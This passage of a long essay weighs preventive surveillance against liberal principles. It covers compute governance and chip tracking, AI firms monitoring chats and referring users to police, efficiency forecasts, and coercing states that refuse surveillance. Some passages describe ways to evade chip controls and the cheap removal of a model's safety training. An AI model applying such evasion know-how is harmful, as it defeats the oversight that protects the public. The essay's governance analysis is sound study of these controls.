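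Nielsen offers this kind of surveillance as an alternative to making AI provably safe, which he thinks would work only if well-intentioned people built all the powerful systems. Surveillance seems to him more naturally preventive than computing power, and more naturally a monopoly. He is surprised at how little harm companies such as Apple and Google appear to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median East German. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition and have rarely divided work among people with different motives, which he finds encouraging because it leaves many obvious improvements to try.

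The same history could also mean that intelligence agencies avoided outside oversight because they didn't want it, in which case better designs will not persuade them to accept it. Nielsen's hope for more competition is also in tension with his view that surveillance tends towards monopoly. He leaves the design for later work, and he is "extremely uneasy" that technological solutions transfer power to the people who understand the technology.

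*Security without Dystopia* comes closer to a design. Drexler imagines AI systems working inside a secure boundary. They can read rich sources of data and follow any clue, but may report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions about particular cases, and substantial evidence of a serious threat gives them wider access, much as a subpoena would. He also describes time limits that close old records to searches. He claims that such a structure could reliably rule out mass surveillance, though he accepts that large systems would be complex, hard to make reliable and hard to trust.

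Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as surveillance. If only people can invade someone's privacy, a citizen loses no privacy when an AI reads his records and never reports them. But in this design the AI reads everyone's records, so anyone who rewrites its reporting rules can learn whatever those records contain about anyone. Calculation inside the boundary is much faster than encrypted calculation because the computers there work on readable data, but this also weakens the protection against the people who control those computers.

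Bostrom is more cautious than either of them. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve structured transparency in practice, and warns that people could subvert a well-intentioned project while carrying it out. He also worries about flaws that appear late, as they did in SecureDNA, and about less democratic imitators. In the purchase example, the imitator could be the same country's next government, which would inherit sellers who already report every sale and would only need to order them to stop encrypting the reports.

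### What a liberal gains

An encrypted detector that covers only laboratory supplies comes much closer to meeting Rawls's test for regulating a liberty than cameras in every home do, because it does not record sermons, party meetings or conversations with journalists. It also partly answers Pettit's republican objection to unused power, because no single official can look into someone's life at will, although three key holders acting together still could.

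The largest benefit of such systems may be that they make cruder ones harder to justify. Trask and colleagues predict that organizations will lose legitimacy when they claim to need a copy of people's data to provide a service. The same applies to governments, as when the NSA argued that it had to search everyone's phone records. Once a government can search encrypted records about as well as readable ones, Rawls's test rules out holding the readable ones.

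But no proof can stop a legislature from changing the rules. A majority could lower the requirement from three keys to two, replace the key holders, or extend the list of suspicious purchases. The new key holders could then open records created under the old rules. The bodies could reduce this danger by replacing their keys every year and destroying the old ones, but nobody could prove that no copy of an old key had survived.

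Cryptography also cannot make people feel free. A chilling effect depends on what people believe about surveillance, and few citizens can check a zero-knowledge proof. They would have to trust experts, who would have to trust the government's account of which detector it was running. A biology student might drop an unusual but harmless project to avoid being assigned a case number, even if nobody ever unlocked her name. The secret ballot is easier to trust because voters can see for themselves that their names are not on the paper.

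## Monitoring AI chips, data centres and user accounts

The encrypted purchase detector still scores every customer. If a dangerous project needed something rare, a state could monitor that instead and leave most people out of the system. Bostrom gives the example of DNA synthesis, where officials can monitor a few firms that make DNA to order far more easily than every laboratory that might own a synthesis machine.

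This works only while the project needs the rare input and few people have it. DNA synthesis is already a doubtful candidate because it has more than 700 known providers. The computing hardware used for the most capable AI is a better one, at least for now.

### Why chips are easier to watch than people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing "compute", or computing power, and most later proposals build on its argument. Developers train an AI model by running an algorithm over a large body of data, which requires chips to perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but a chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time.

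Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. Large training runs are detectable because they often need thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas nobody can withdraw an algorithm that is already on the internet. Compute is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and operations. Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain, especially chip design and fabrication, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

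Monitoring would also affect very few people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They estimate that renting enough of them for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so a private individual is unlikely to do so by accident. That estimate is cautious, since the prices and speeds they assume give about $520 million.

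### From a chip registry to inspections

A monitoring regime would begin with a registry of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an advanced chip, and each chip carries a unique ID. Random audits and hardware-based location checks would come later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners also register each chip's location and update the entry when they sell the chip.

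Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, so the next step is for those providers to check who their large customers are, much as banks do. According to Sastry and colleagues, a provider could use facts it already has, such as which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, and how the chips are connected. It would not have to read the customer's data. A customer could try to avoid the checks by splitting a training run among several providers, so somebody would have to compare the providers' records.

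Developers would also report any training run above a set number of operations. Some governments have already adopted such thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission. A California law signed in September 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

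Finally, somebody has to verify that the chips are doing what their owners claim. This step is the least developed because inspectors must distinguish chips training a new model from chips running an existing one. Sastry and colleagues hope hardware will eventually be able to confirm compliance by reporting a single bit of information, using cryptographic methods like those that could protect purchase records.

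| Step | What the authority learns | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it is | Proposed; Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips |
| Customer checks | Who rents a great deal of computing power | A US order of 2023 called for them for foreign customers; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Reports of large training runs | Who is training the largest models | Law in the European Union |
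| Verification at data centres | What the chips are doing | Proposed |

The American bill in the first row, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Act would let the government choose from methods including inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and "pings". In a ping check, a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check does not show what the chip is calculating.

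The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

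Even if the technology works, the Act may be easy to evade. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March committee text allows "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the date could move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection doesn't require any. The Act would also cover only chips that leave the United States, and it would not limit what anyone trains on them.

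### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan for limiting training itself comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Several existing models exceed the upper limit, including the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

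Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in five years. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections to find existing chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to monitored chips.

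The treaty would also restrict research on better AI algorithms, which would involve monitoring people more than machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. States would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to centralize chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That could happen only if someone can control a superintelligence, and their main argument for the treaty is that nobody is on track to learn how. Their proposed safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and multilateral control, are a better answer because the case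 for them doesn't depend on who, if anyone, could control a superintelligence.

No government has adopted the treaty. Its drafters say the political will does not yet exist and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

### What AI companies look for in conversations

Chip monitoring limits who can build a powerful model, but most people only use models that others have built. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can examine what users type, and some companies now use this access to prevent violence.

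According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), when its systems detect a ChatGPT user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban the account, and if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer people at risk of harming themselves to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Since May 2026, adults have been able to choose a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if its systems and reviewers find reason for concern about the user (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Unlike a police referral, this alert requires the user's prior consent.

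The software at first mainly had to recognize a dangerous message, but OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a harder task, detecting risk from subtle cues that build up over time. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, ChatGPT may become more cautious even about seemingly harmless questions after signs of possible violence in recent chats. It can also end the conversation, and repeated incidents can lead to a suspension. Such cues are hard to interpret because people also discuss violence when talking about fiction, history and politics, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

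OpenAI announced its police referrals in the middle of a long post about mental health, and many people were furious, the journalist Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. OpenAI now says that people can appeal against bans. Under separate rules on requests for child sexual abuse material, a suspended user gets an email with the reason, the length of the suspension and a link for appeals, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI presumably does not tell users when a reviewer reads their conversation and takes no action.

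OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To interpret that number, an outsider would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many the reviewers read, and how many of the people referred were planning violence. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may include some of these figures.

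Less is known about Anthropic's practice. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company reported two conversations to police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so. Brinsa is a consultant writing on his own site, and Anthropic may have explained its practice elsewhere.

### Threats that are not yet imminent

Account monitoring has probably prevented some violence. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a bzh.life article citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. A court gave the man eight years' probation and banned him from contacting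 the woman or owning a gun. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

A case in Canada shows the danger of a high threshold for alerting the police. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the account of a person who had repeatedly asked about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, an OpenAI official, defended the decision before a British public inquiry, saying the company had not found the "credible and imminent" planning that its threshold required. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

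Like Justice Brandeis's requirement of an imminent danger, the threshold protects people who write angry or violent things they will never act on. But about eight months passed between the suspension and the killings, so an attack may well not have been imminent in June. The threshold fits Type-1 dangers badly because someone preparing a biological weapon might also need months, and the attack would look least imminent when the police could most easily intervene.

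Companies are under pressure to lower their threshold for reporting users to the police. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to alert the police. Like the Panopticon's officers, reviewers have more to fear from missing a killer than from raising a false alarm. If companies had to pay damages for failing to report attackers, but not for reporting innocent users by mistake, they would have good reason to report anyone they had doubts about.

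### How soon the targets shrink

Chip and account monitoring both work only if dangerous AI needs a large data centre, or at least a company's servers. Physics dictates a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but no one knows of a comparable minimum amount of computing that would keep dangerous AI out of reach of small groups. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

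Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations to train today. A hundred chips running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost eight years, so a developer would use thousands. If efficiency triples each year, the capability will need only about 4 × 10²² operations after five years, and the same 100 chips will finish in 12 days. If efficiency improves sixfold each year instead, a single chip will finish in about 37 days.

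Published estimates of the rate differ widely. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites one study that found efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and another that found efficiency in language models doubled every 8.4 months. The second study's 95 per cent confidence interval is 5.3 to 13 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.9-fold to 4.8-fold. Scher and colleagues use a round figure of threefold a year.

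| Yearly gain | Basis | Operations needed after five years | Time on 100 chips | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition | 7 × 10²³ | 7 months | 59 years |
| 2.7-fold | Language models, central estimate | 7 × 10²² | 20 days | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | Round figure | 4 × 10²² | 12 days | 3.3 years |
| 4.8-fold | Language models, fast end | 4 × 10²¹ | 27 hours | 113 days |
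| 6-fold | Faster than these estimates | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 9 hours | 37 days |

Kembery thinks AI systems could take over much of the research on algorithms, which would make the sixfold row more plausible. He also warns that progress could plateau. The arithmetic ignores limits on a chip's memory and assumes methods developed for large models work equally well on small ones. But it also leaves out improvements in chips, which would shorten every time in the table. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

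As algorithms improve, regulators have to lower their threshold by the same factor every year to keep catching the same capability. Their search would move from a few giant data centres to universities and small firms, and eventually to homes. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, then after five years a gaming computer with an eighth of the speed of the chip in the table could reach that capability in about ten months. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable", so they want to restrict research. Unless algorithms stop improving, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would, in about 18 months, take 16 unmonitored chips only a year to produce.

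Some dangerous models may already be too small to detect by monitoring chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Sixteen chips could perform 10²³ operations in about six months. The American executive order of 2023 tried to allow for this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. But enforcing a threshold that low requires officials to find much smaller groups of chips.

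Developers can also make capabilities freely available by publishing a model's parameters. Others can then use the model without repeating the training, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. People whom OpenAI bans can turn to an open-weight model, which may be less capable but can be used without anyone reporting them.

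### What a delay can buy

Monitoring can be useful even if it eventually fails, because it gives society more time to develop the protective technologies that Bostrom wants to speed up. Sastry and colleagues accept that better hardware and software will erode chip controls. They conclude that society must use its most powerful, governable computers to build defences before ungoverned computers gain the same capabilities.

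The length of the delay depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A group with 16 unmonitored chips can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. If a new capability first needs 10²⁵ operations, efficiency has to improve about fiftyfold before that group can train it in a year. This would take about 7.5 years at the slowest rate in the table, 3.6 years at threefold annual gains and 2.2 years at sixfold. A capability that first needs 10²⁶ operations gives defenders another two years at threefold gains. These estimates apply only if nobody publishes or steals the model.

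Whether three or four years is enough depends on the kind of defence. In computer security, a company could use the newest model to find and repair flaws before criminals get models of the same strength. The defender stays ahead as long as the best models need the most hardware, which monitoring can still find. The delay helps less in biology, because a germ that was lethal when the model was new is just as lethal four years later. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, but getting governments everywhere to screen DNA orders takes longer.

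Scher and colleagues expect, as a matter of judgement, that at least one technology, possibly biological weapons, will be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. If they are right, a delay would only postpone the choice between accepting the danger and watching everyone. That would still have some value, because people would live freely in the meantime and might learn whether the danger is real.

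### Firms' hardware and the liberty of researchers

Rawls's right to personal property does not cover factories, and a data centre is much more like a factory than a personal belonging. A legislature may therefore require companies to register their chips, identify large customers and report training runs for the same ordinary reasons that let it regulate power stations, without having to prove that a black ball exists.

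The liberal has to be more careful about what inspectors can see. Data centres also process the files of newspapers, churches and political parties, and an official who can read everything on the chips can read those too. Customer checks based on rental hours and chip types avoid this, while continuous physical access to the machines may not. A government that decides who may use large computers could also deny them to its critics. Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards that would make such abuse harder: judicial review, whistleblower protection, public reports and a review of the rules at least once a year.

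Restrictions on research differ because they limit what people may investigate and tell one another. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate the agreement they propose. Their argument uses Learned Hand's reasoning, which Rawls rejects for political speech.

A defender could reply that a training method is a technical instruction rather than a political doctrine, and that governments already keep some nuclear research secret. This is a reasonable defence of restricting the publication of a particular algorithm, which most citizens don't need in order to judge their institutions. It is a weaker defence of interviewing tens of thousands of researchers about their work, perhaps for decades. Some of those researchers would also be the people best able to tell the public that the restrictions were unnecessary.

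### Private conversations

People use AI models to draft political leaflets, ask about illnesses and test religious doubts they would not mention to a friend. These conversations are close to the centre of freedom of thought and liberty of conscience. Reading them to find dangerous people would need a much stronger justification than counting AI chips.

OpenAI is a private company, and its users can go elsewhere, so its rules are not laws that restrict a liberty. Its software has to process every message to answer it, so the intrusion begins when the software passes a conversation to a human reviewer. It becomes a matter for the state when the reviewer calls the police. If courts make companies liable for every attacker they fail to report, the courts will in effect create a public duty that no legislature has debated, which is to monitor conversations.

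Reporting a specific plan to kill a particular person is easy to defend, because the plan shows the kind of intent that the traditional law of attempts required. The case for reporting someone is much weaker when the evidence is months of subtle cues that make them seem dangerous, especially if those cues include political anger.

Rawls's tests of alternatives and of undue burden also count against the present arrangement. OpenAI has been testing a system for business customers called Private Safety Processing, according to *OpenAI заборонить зловживати розмовами з ChatGT* in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна. The customer holds the encryption keys, and the company receives only a narrow signal about the type of violation, so its staff can't read the text even after an alarm. If this works, a less intrusive way of detecting misuse exists, and there seems to be little reason to offer it to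 banks but not to private citizens. The most serious cases would still need a reviewer, because somebody has to read a threat before deciding whether to send the police.

### Home computers

Monitoring what people do on their own computers would fail the liberal test almost as clearly as putting cameras in their homes. A personal computer holds its owner's letters, photographs and private notes, and unlike a data centre it is clearly personal property in Rawls's sense. Software that only checked for large training runs would be less intrusive than software that read files. But the state would need lasting control over every computer to stop a determined person from switching the software off or disguising a run, and the next government could change what the software looked for.

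Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware from monitoring. A legislature could write this into law by setting a fixed minimum number of chips, below which officials may not inspect anything. As efficiency improved, dangerous AI would need fewer chips, and the law would cover less and less of it. A government that wanted to monitor hardware in people's homes would have to ask for that power openly.

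## Forcing surveillance on states that refuse it

If a government openly asks for preventive surveillance, voters can say no, or a court can rule it unconstitutional. Other countries normally have no right to object to that decision. Bostrom thinks they would have that right if one person in the refusing country could kill billions of people around the world.

### A country that protects privacy

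Bostrom imagines a biological black ball so powerful that a single malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions. He writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to continuously watch and control its citizens. A state might refuse because it values personal freedom very highly or its constitution guarantees privacy. He calls such a state "a delinquent member of the international community", even if its institutions otherwise work well. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would put the rest of the world in far greater danger.

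The passage is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns a weapon that needs to be used only once, and Bostrom adds in brackets that a state could rely on other mechanisms if they prevented misuse with virtually perfect reliability. A country that achieved this by locking up a few rare ingredients would have met its obligation without surveillance.

A rough calculation shows why Bostrom will not tolerate even one refusing country. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and each plotter who isn't stopped has a 1 per cent chance of releasing the germ. A refusing country of 10 million people has 10 plotters, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. The rest of the world has about 7,990 plotters, but if surveillance misses only one in a million of them, their combined chance of success is below 0.01 per cent. Almost all the remaining danger comes from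 a country with one eight-hundredth of the world's population. Plotters could also move there, and Bostrom notes that people with bad intentions can already seek out countries with lax biosecurity rules. If 100 more plotters arrived, the chance of a release would rise to 67 per cent.

But the result depends on near-perfect surveillance everywhere else. If the watching states missed one plotter in a hundred, their own plotters would have a 55 per cent chance of causing the pandemic, and the refusing country would raise the total only to 59 per cent. It could fairly reply that its neighbours endangered it more than it endangered them. Their complaint is strong only once their own systems work almost perfectly, and no state is close to that.

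### Why the argument needs a global authority

Countries can also fail to act even when they have no principled objection. A government may let others pay for expensive precautions and skip its own, as some do with climate change. The global authority that Bostrom describes could compel it to do its share. If nuclear powers could each win by striking first, the authority could order them to dismantle their weapons. It could then send inspectors with whatever powers they needed to prevent anyone from rebuilding them, or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case somebody cheated.

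He doubts that governments could negotiate such an arrangement after a danger has appeared. By the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. He finds the historical record mixed, since governments protected the ozone layer but have done much less well with global warming.

A dominant superpower would not need other states to sign a treaty. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, the rise of such a power would "theoretically be satisfactory", and he adds in a footnote that a state with so much power would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance. He is describing what would stabilize a vulnerable world, not recommending it or calling it legitimate. A liberal has to insist on legitimate means, so it matters a great deal which kind of global authority is proposed.

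### Rawls on world government

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagines representatives of peoples, rather than of individuals, agreeing on terms for dealing with one another. They agree to respect each other's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights, stay out of each other's affairs and go to war only in self-defence. These terms bind liberal societies and those he calls "decent", which are not liberal but are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members. He calls states that reject the terms "outlaw states".

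Rawls does not want a world state to enforce them. Following Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that a world government would either be a global despotism or rule a fragile empire torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom.

In *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, Kleingeld disputes the reading of Kant that Rawls relies on. On that reading, Kant favoured a voluntary league of states and rejected a world federation as dangerous, unrealistic and incoherent. Kleingeld argues that Kant defended the league but kept a world federation as his ideal. If Kleingeld is correct, Rawls cannot cite Kant in support, but Rawls's prediction may still be right.

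Rawls's prediction is about how people and governments behave, so technology could change whether it holds. Kant thought laws lost their force as a government's territory grew, but a world government that could watch everyone might fairly easily hold its empire together. That would remove the prediction's second danger, civil strife, but worsen the first, despotism, because rebellions would be less likely to free anyone.

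A liberal can reject a world state and still support interfering in states' affairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, most liberal theorists want authoritative global institutions that would significantly alter the traditional powers of sovereign states. Rawls denies that states have a right to unlimited autonomy in their internal affairs, which leaves room for some kinds of pressure on a state that refuses surveillance.

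### Inspection by treaty

Liberals can accept a treaty more easily than any other kind of global authority, because each state consents to it and Rawls expects peoples to keep their agreements. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. A similar treaty for biology could let inspectors visit high-risk laboratories and DNA suppliers. A country whose constitution protects private homes could accept these inspections without a constitutional amendment.

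However, inspecting a government's facilities is different from checking that it watches its people. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, which inspectors can visit. If someone could make the lethal germ in a garage, inspectors would have to verify that the government was monitoring garages, so the treaty would require the surveillance the country had refused.

States can also stay out of a treaty or leave it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding verification collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A treaty with a few holdouts can still do a lot against ordinary proliferation, but it may offer little protection if one holdout could cause a catastrophe by using a weapon once.

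Many countries would lack the required safeguards without having refused them, perhaps because they cannot pay for laboratory inspectors or have never considered the question. Rawls recognizes a duty to assist societies that lack the means to govern themselves well, so the first response to a missing safeguard would be to offer help building it.

### Coercion by allied states

A country that had the means for preventive surveillance and still refused it could face trade sanctions, a quarantine or, as a last resort, an invasion. *Japan's China engagement conundrum*, a 2020 opinion article in The Japan Times, summarizes Rawls's view that decent peoples should have no dealings with outlaw states except joint efforts to make them reform, and may wage a just war against them in the worst cases.

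The refusing state does not fit Rawls's description of an outlaw. It respects human rights, arguably more than its neighbours do, and has no plans to attack anybody. Rawls lets well-ordered peoples fight only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that an outlaw state's expansionist policies seriously endanger them. He says they should also keep some nuclear weapons to prevent outlaw states from obtaining and using them. Neither provision allows force against a peaceful democracy because its residents might include a murderer.

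Rawls's view of intervention also counts against coercion. *Beyond Democracy Promotion* argues that Rawls's interpretation of Kant offers a robust alternative to the Western policy of promoting democracy abroad. If liberal states may not force democracy on a decent but undemocratic people, it would be strange to let them force surveillance on a democratic one. A defender of coercion could answer that outsiders who promote democracy claim to be helping the people they pressure, while outsiders who demand surveillance are protecting themselves. In the single-germ case, they would have a claim close to self-defence.

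Rawls accepts that in what he calls a "supreme emergency", a state may set aside even the rule against attacking civilians. He thinks this may have justified Britain's bombing of German cities while Britain was fighting Nazi Germany alone, but not the later bombing of Dresden or Hiroshima. So he could presumably accept sanctions, and perhaps force, against a state whose refusal of surveillance threatened billions of lives. The allies would first have to show that the weapon existed, that help and inspection had failed, and that their own safeguards worked.

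States that go to war to impose surveillance could easily be wrong about the danger. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the claim that it had weapons of mass destruction, and afterwards found no stockpiles. The danger from a state that refuses surveillance would be even harder to judge, because it would come from what unknown private individuals might do rather than from weapons the government held.

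The burden would also fall unequally. Allies can coerce a small country into accepting surveillance, but they can't invade a nuclear power to impose it. The Japan Times argued in 2020 that China and Russia had come to resemble what Rawls called outlaw states, and that the United States was drifting into political crisis. Those three countries have over a fifth of the world's population and, if plotters are evenly spread, over a fifth of the plotters. A scheme that exempts them can't provide the protection the allies would be fighting for.

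### Rule by one power

A superpower strong enough to coerce even these states would close the gap in surveillance, but the other peoples would then have no say in the rules. They could not vote out the superpower's leaders, and its inspectors would be unlikely to inspect the superpower itself. Rawls holds that peoples are equal parties to the agreements that bind them, so he would have to reject this as a permanent arrangement, even if he tolerated it in an emergency.

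Bostrom shares some of this concern. He writes that a world order with one government has a "single point of failure", because whoever captured it might end political progress for good. He adds that a global institution would be further from the people it governs than a national one, and might be more prone to bureaucratic paralysis or to losing sight of the public interest. These worries apply at least as strongly to a dominant superpower, which is accountable at most to its own citizens.

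He also writes that, given effective global governance, the problem of a safe first strike becomes trivial, because the authority forbids it. A critic can object that having the power to solve a problem doesn't give a government the motive to solve it. National governments already have full power over their farm and fuel subsidies, and many keep paying subsidies that harm the public because a small, organized group benefits. A world government could spread such costs over billions more people, each with even less reason to notice. It would also need military technology that no one else had in order to keep its position, so it might search for black balls and keep them. Governments committed some of the largest mass killings in history within their own territory, and a world state would not prevent such killings.

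The point about motives is hard to answer, and Bostrom avoids it mainly by assuming that the governance is effective. The prediction about weapons is more doubtful. A government without foreign rivals would have less need for new weapons than today's states, unless it expected large revolts. It might expect them, because many people would probably resist a government that forced them to wear cameras.

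### Where AI diplomacy stands

No government has proposed anything this ambitious for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The two countries have also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

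Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, neither side announced a major breakthrough, and they met amid new American limits on chip exports and a Chinese threat of countermeasures. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

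Test methods and incident alerts leave each country to check its own companies, so they are much weaker than the draft treaty on superintelligence, under which inspectors would verify what happens in data centres. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. So the country that leads in AI, and would be among the best placed to impose a scheme on others, currently refuses to accept one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it but does not require them to apply it to national security.

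### A case against requiring democracy

A state may refuse surveillance simply because its voters don't want it. Outsiders could try to overrule those voters, or the state could have a different constitution that allows them to be overruled. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) argue that Rawls's own theory gives some reason to allow such a constitution. They apply the original position to existential risk, which Rawls never discussed, to question equal political liberty, the equal right of all citizens to vote and hold office. The argument has five steps.

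1. The parties in the original position do not know which generation they belong to, so they choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. An existential catastrophe would permanently destroy people's ability to develop and exercise their two moral powers, so the parties care greatly about preventing one.
3. Voter ignorance, irrationality and short-termism make it doubtful that democracy always minimizes existential risk.
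4. Some liberal but undemocratic system might do better.
5. The parties therefore have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

For the second step, Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that total existential risk over the next century is about one in six. They also point out that Rawls accepts a principle that comes before even the basic liberties, which is that a society must meet people's basic needs so that they can use their liberties, and people must be alive to use them.

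The third step relies on political science. One vote almost never decides an election, so it is rational for most people not to study policy. For the same reason, believing something false about politics does an individual voter almost no harm, while questioning it may lose him friends. Politicians who want to be re-elected favour benefits that voters can see soon, and leave the burdens to people who can't yet vote.

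Porter and Gibbons propose "political experimentalism" instead of requiring democracy. Societies could try systems that give more weight to informed voters, or that choose legislators by lot, as long as they keep liberty of conscience, fair equality of opportunity and the rest of Rawls's principles, which would rule out dictatorship.

They do not claim to know which system would minimize existential risk, and they acknowledge that it might be democracy. They add that their reason for not requiring democracy, though significant, may not be decisive, because they do not evaluate Rawls's other arguments for equal political liberty, above all the argument that it supports citizens' self-respect.

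### Objections and answers

Porter and Gibbons reply to several objections that a follower of Rawls or a democrat might raise.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
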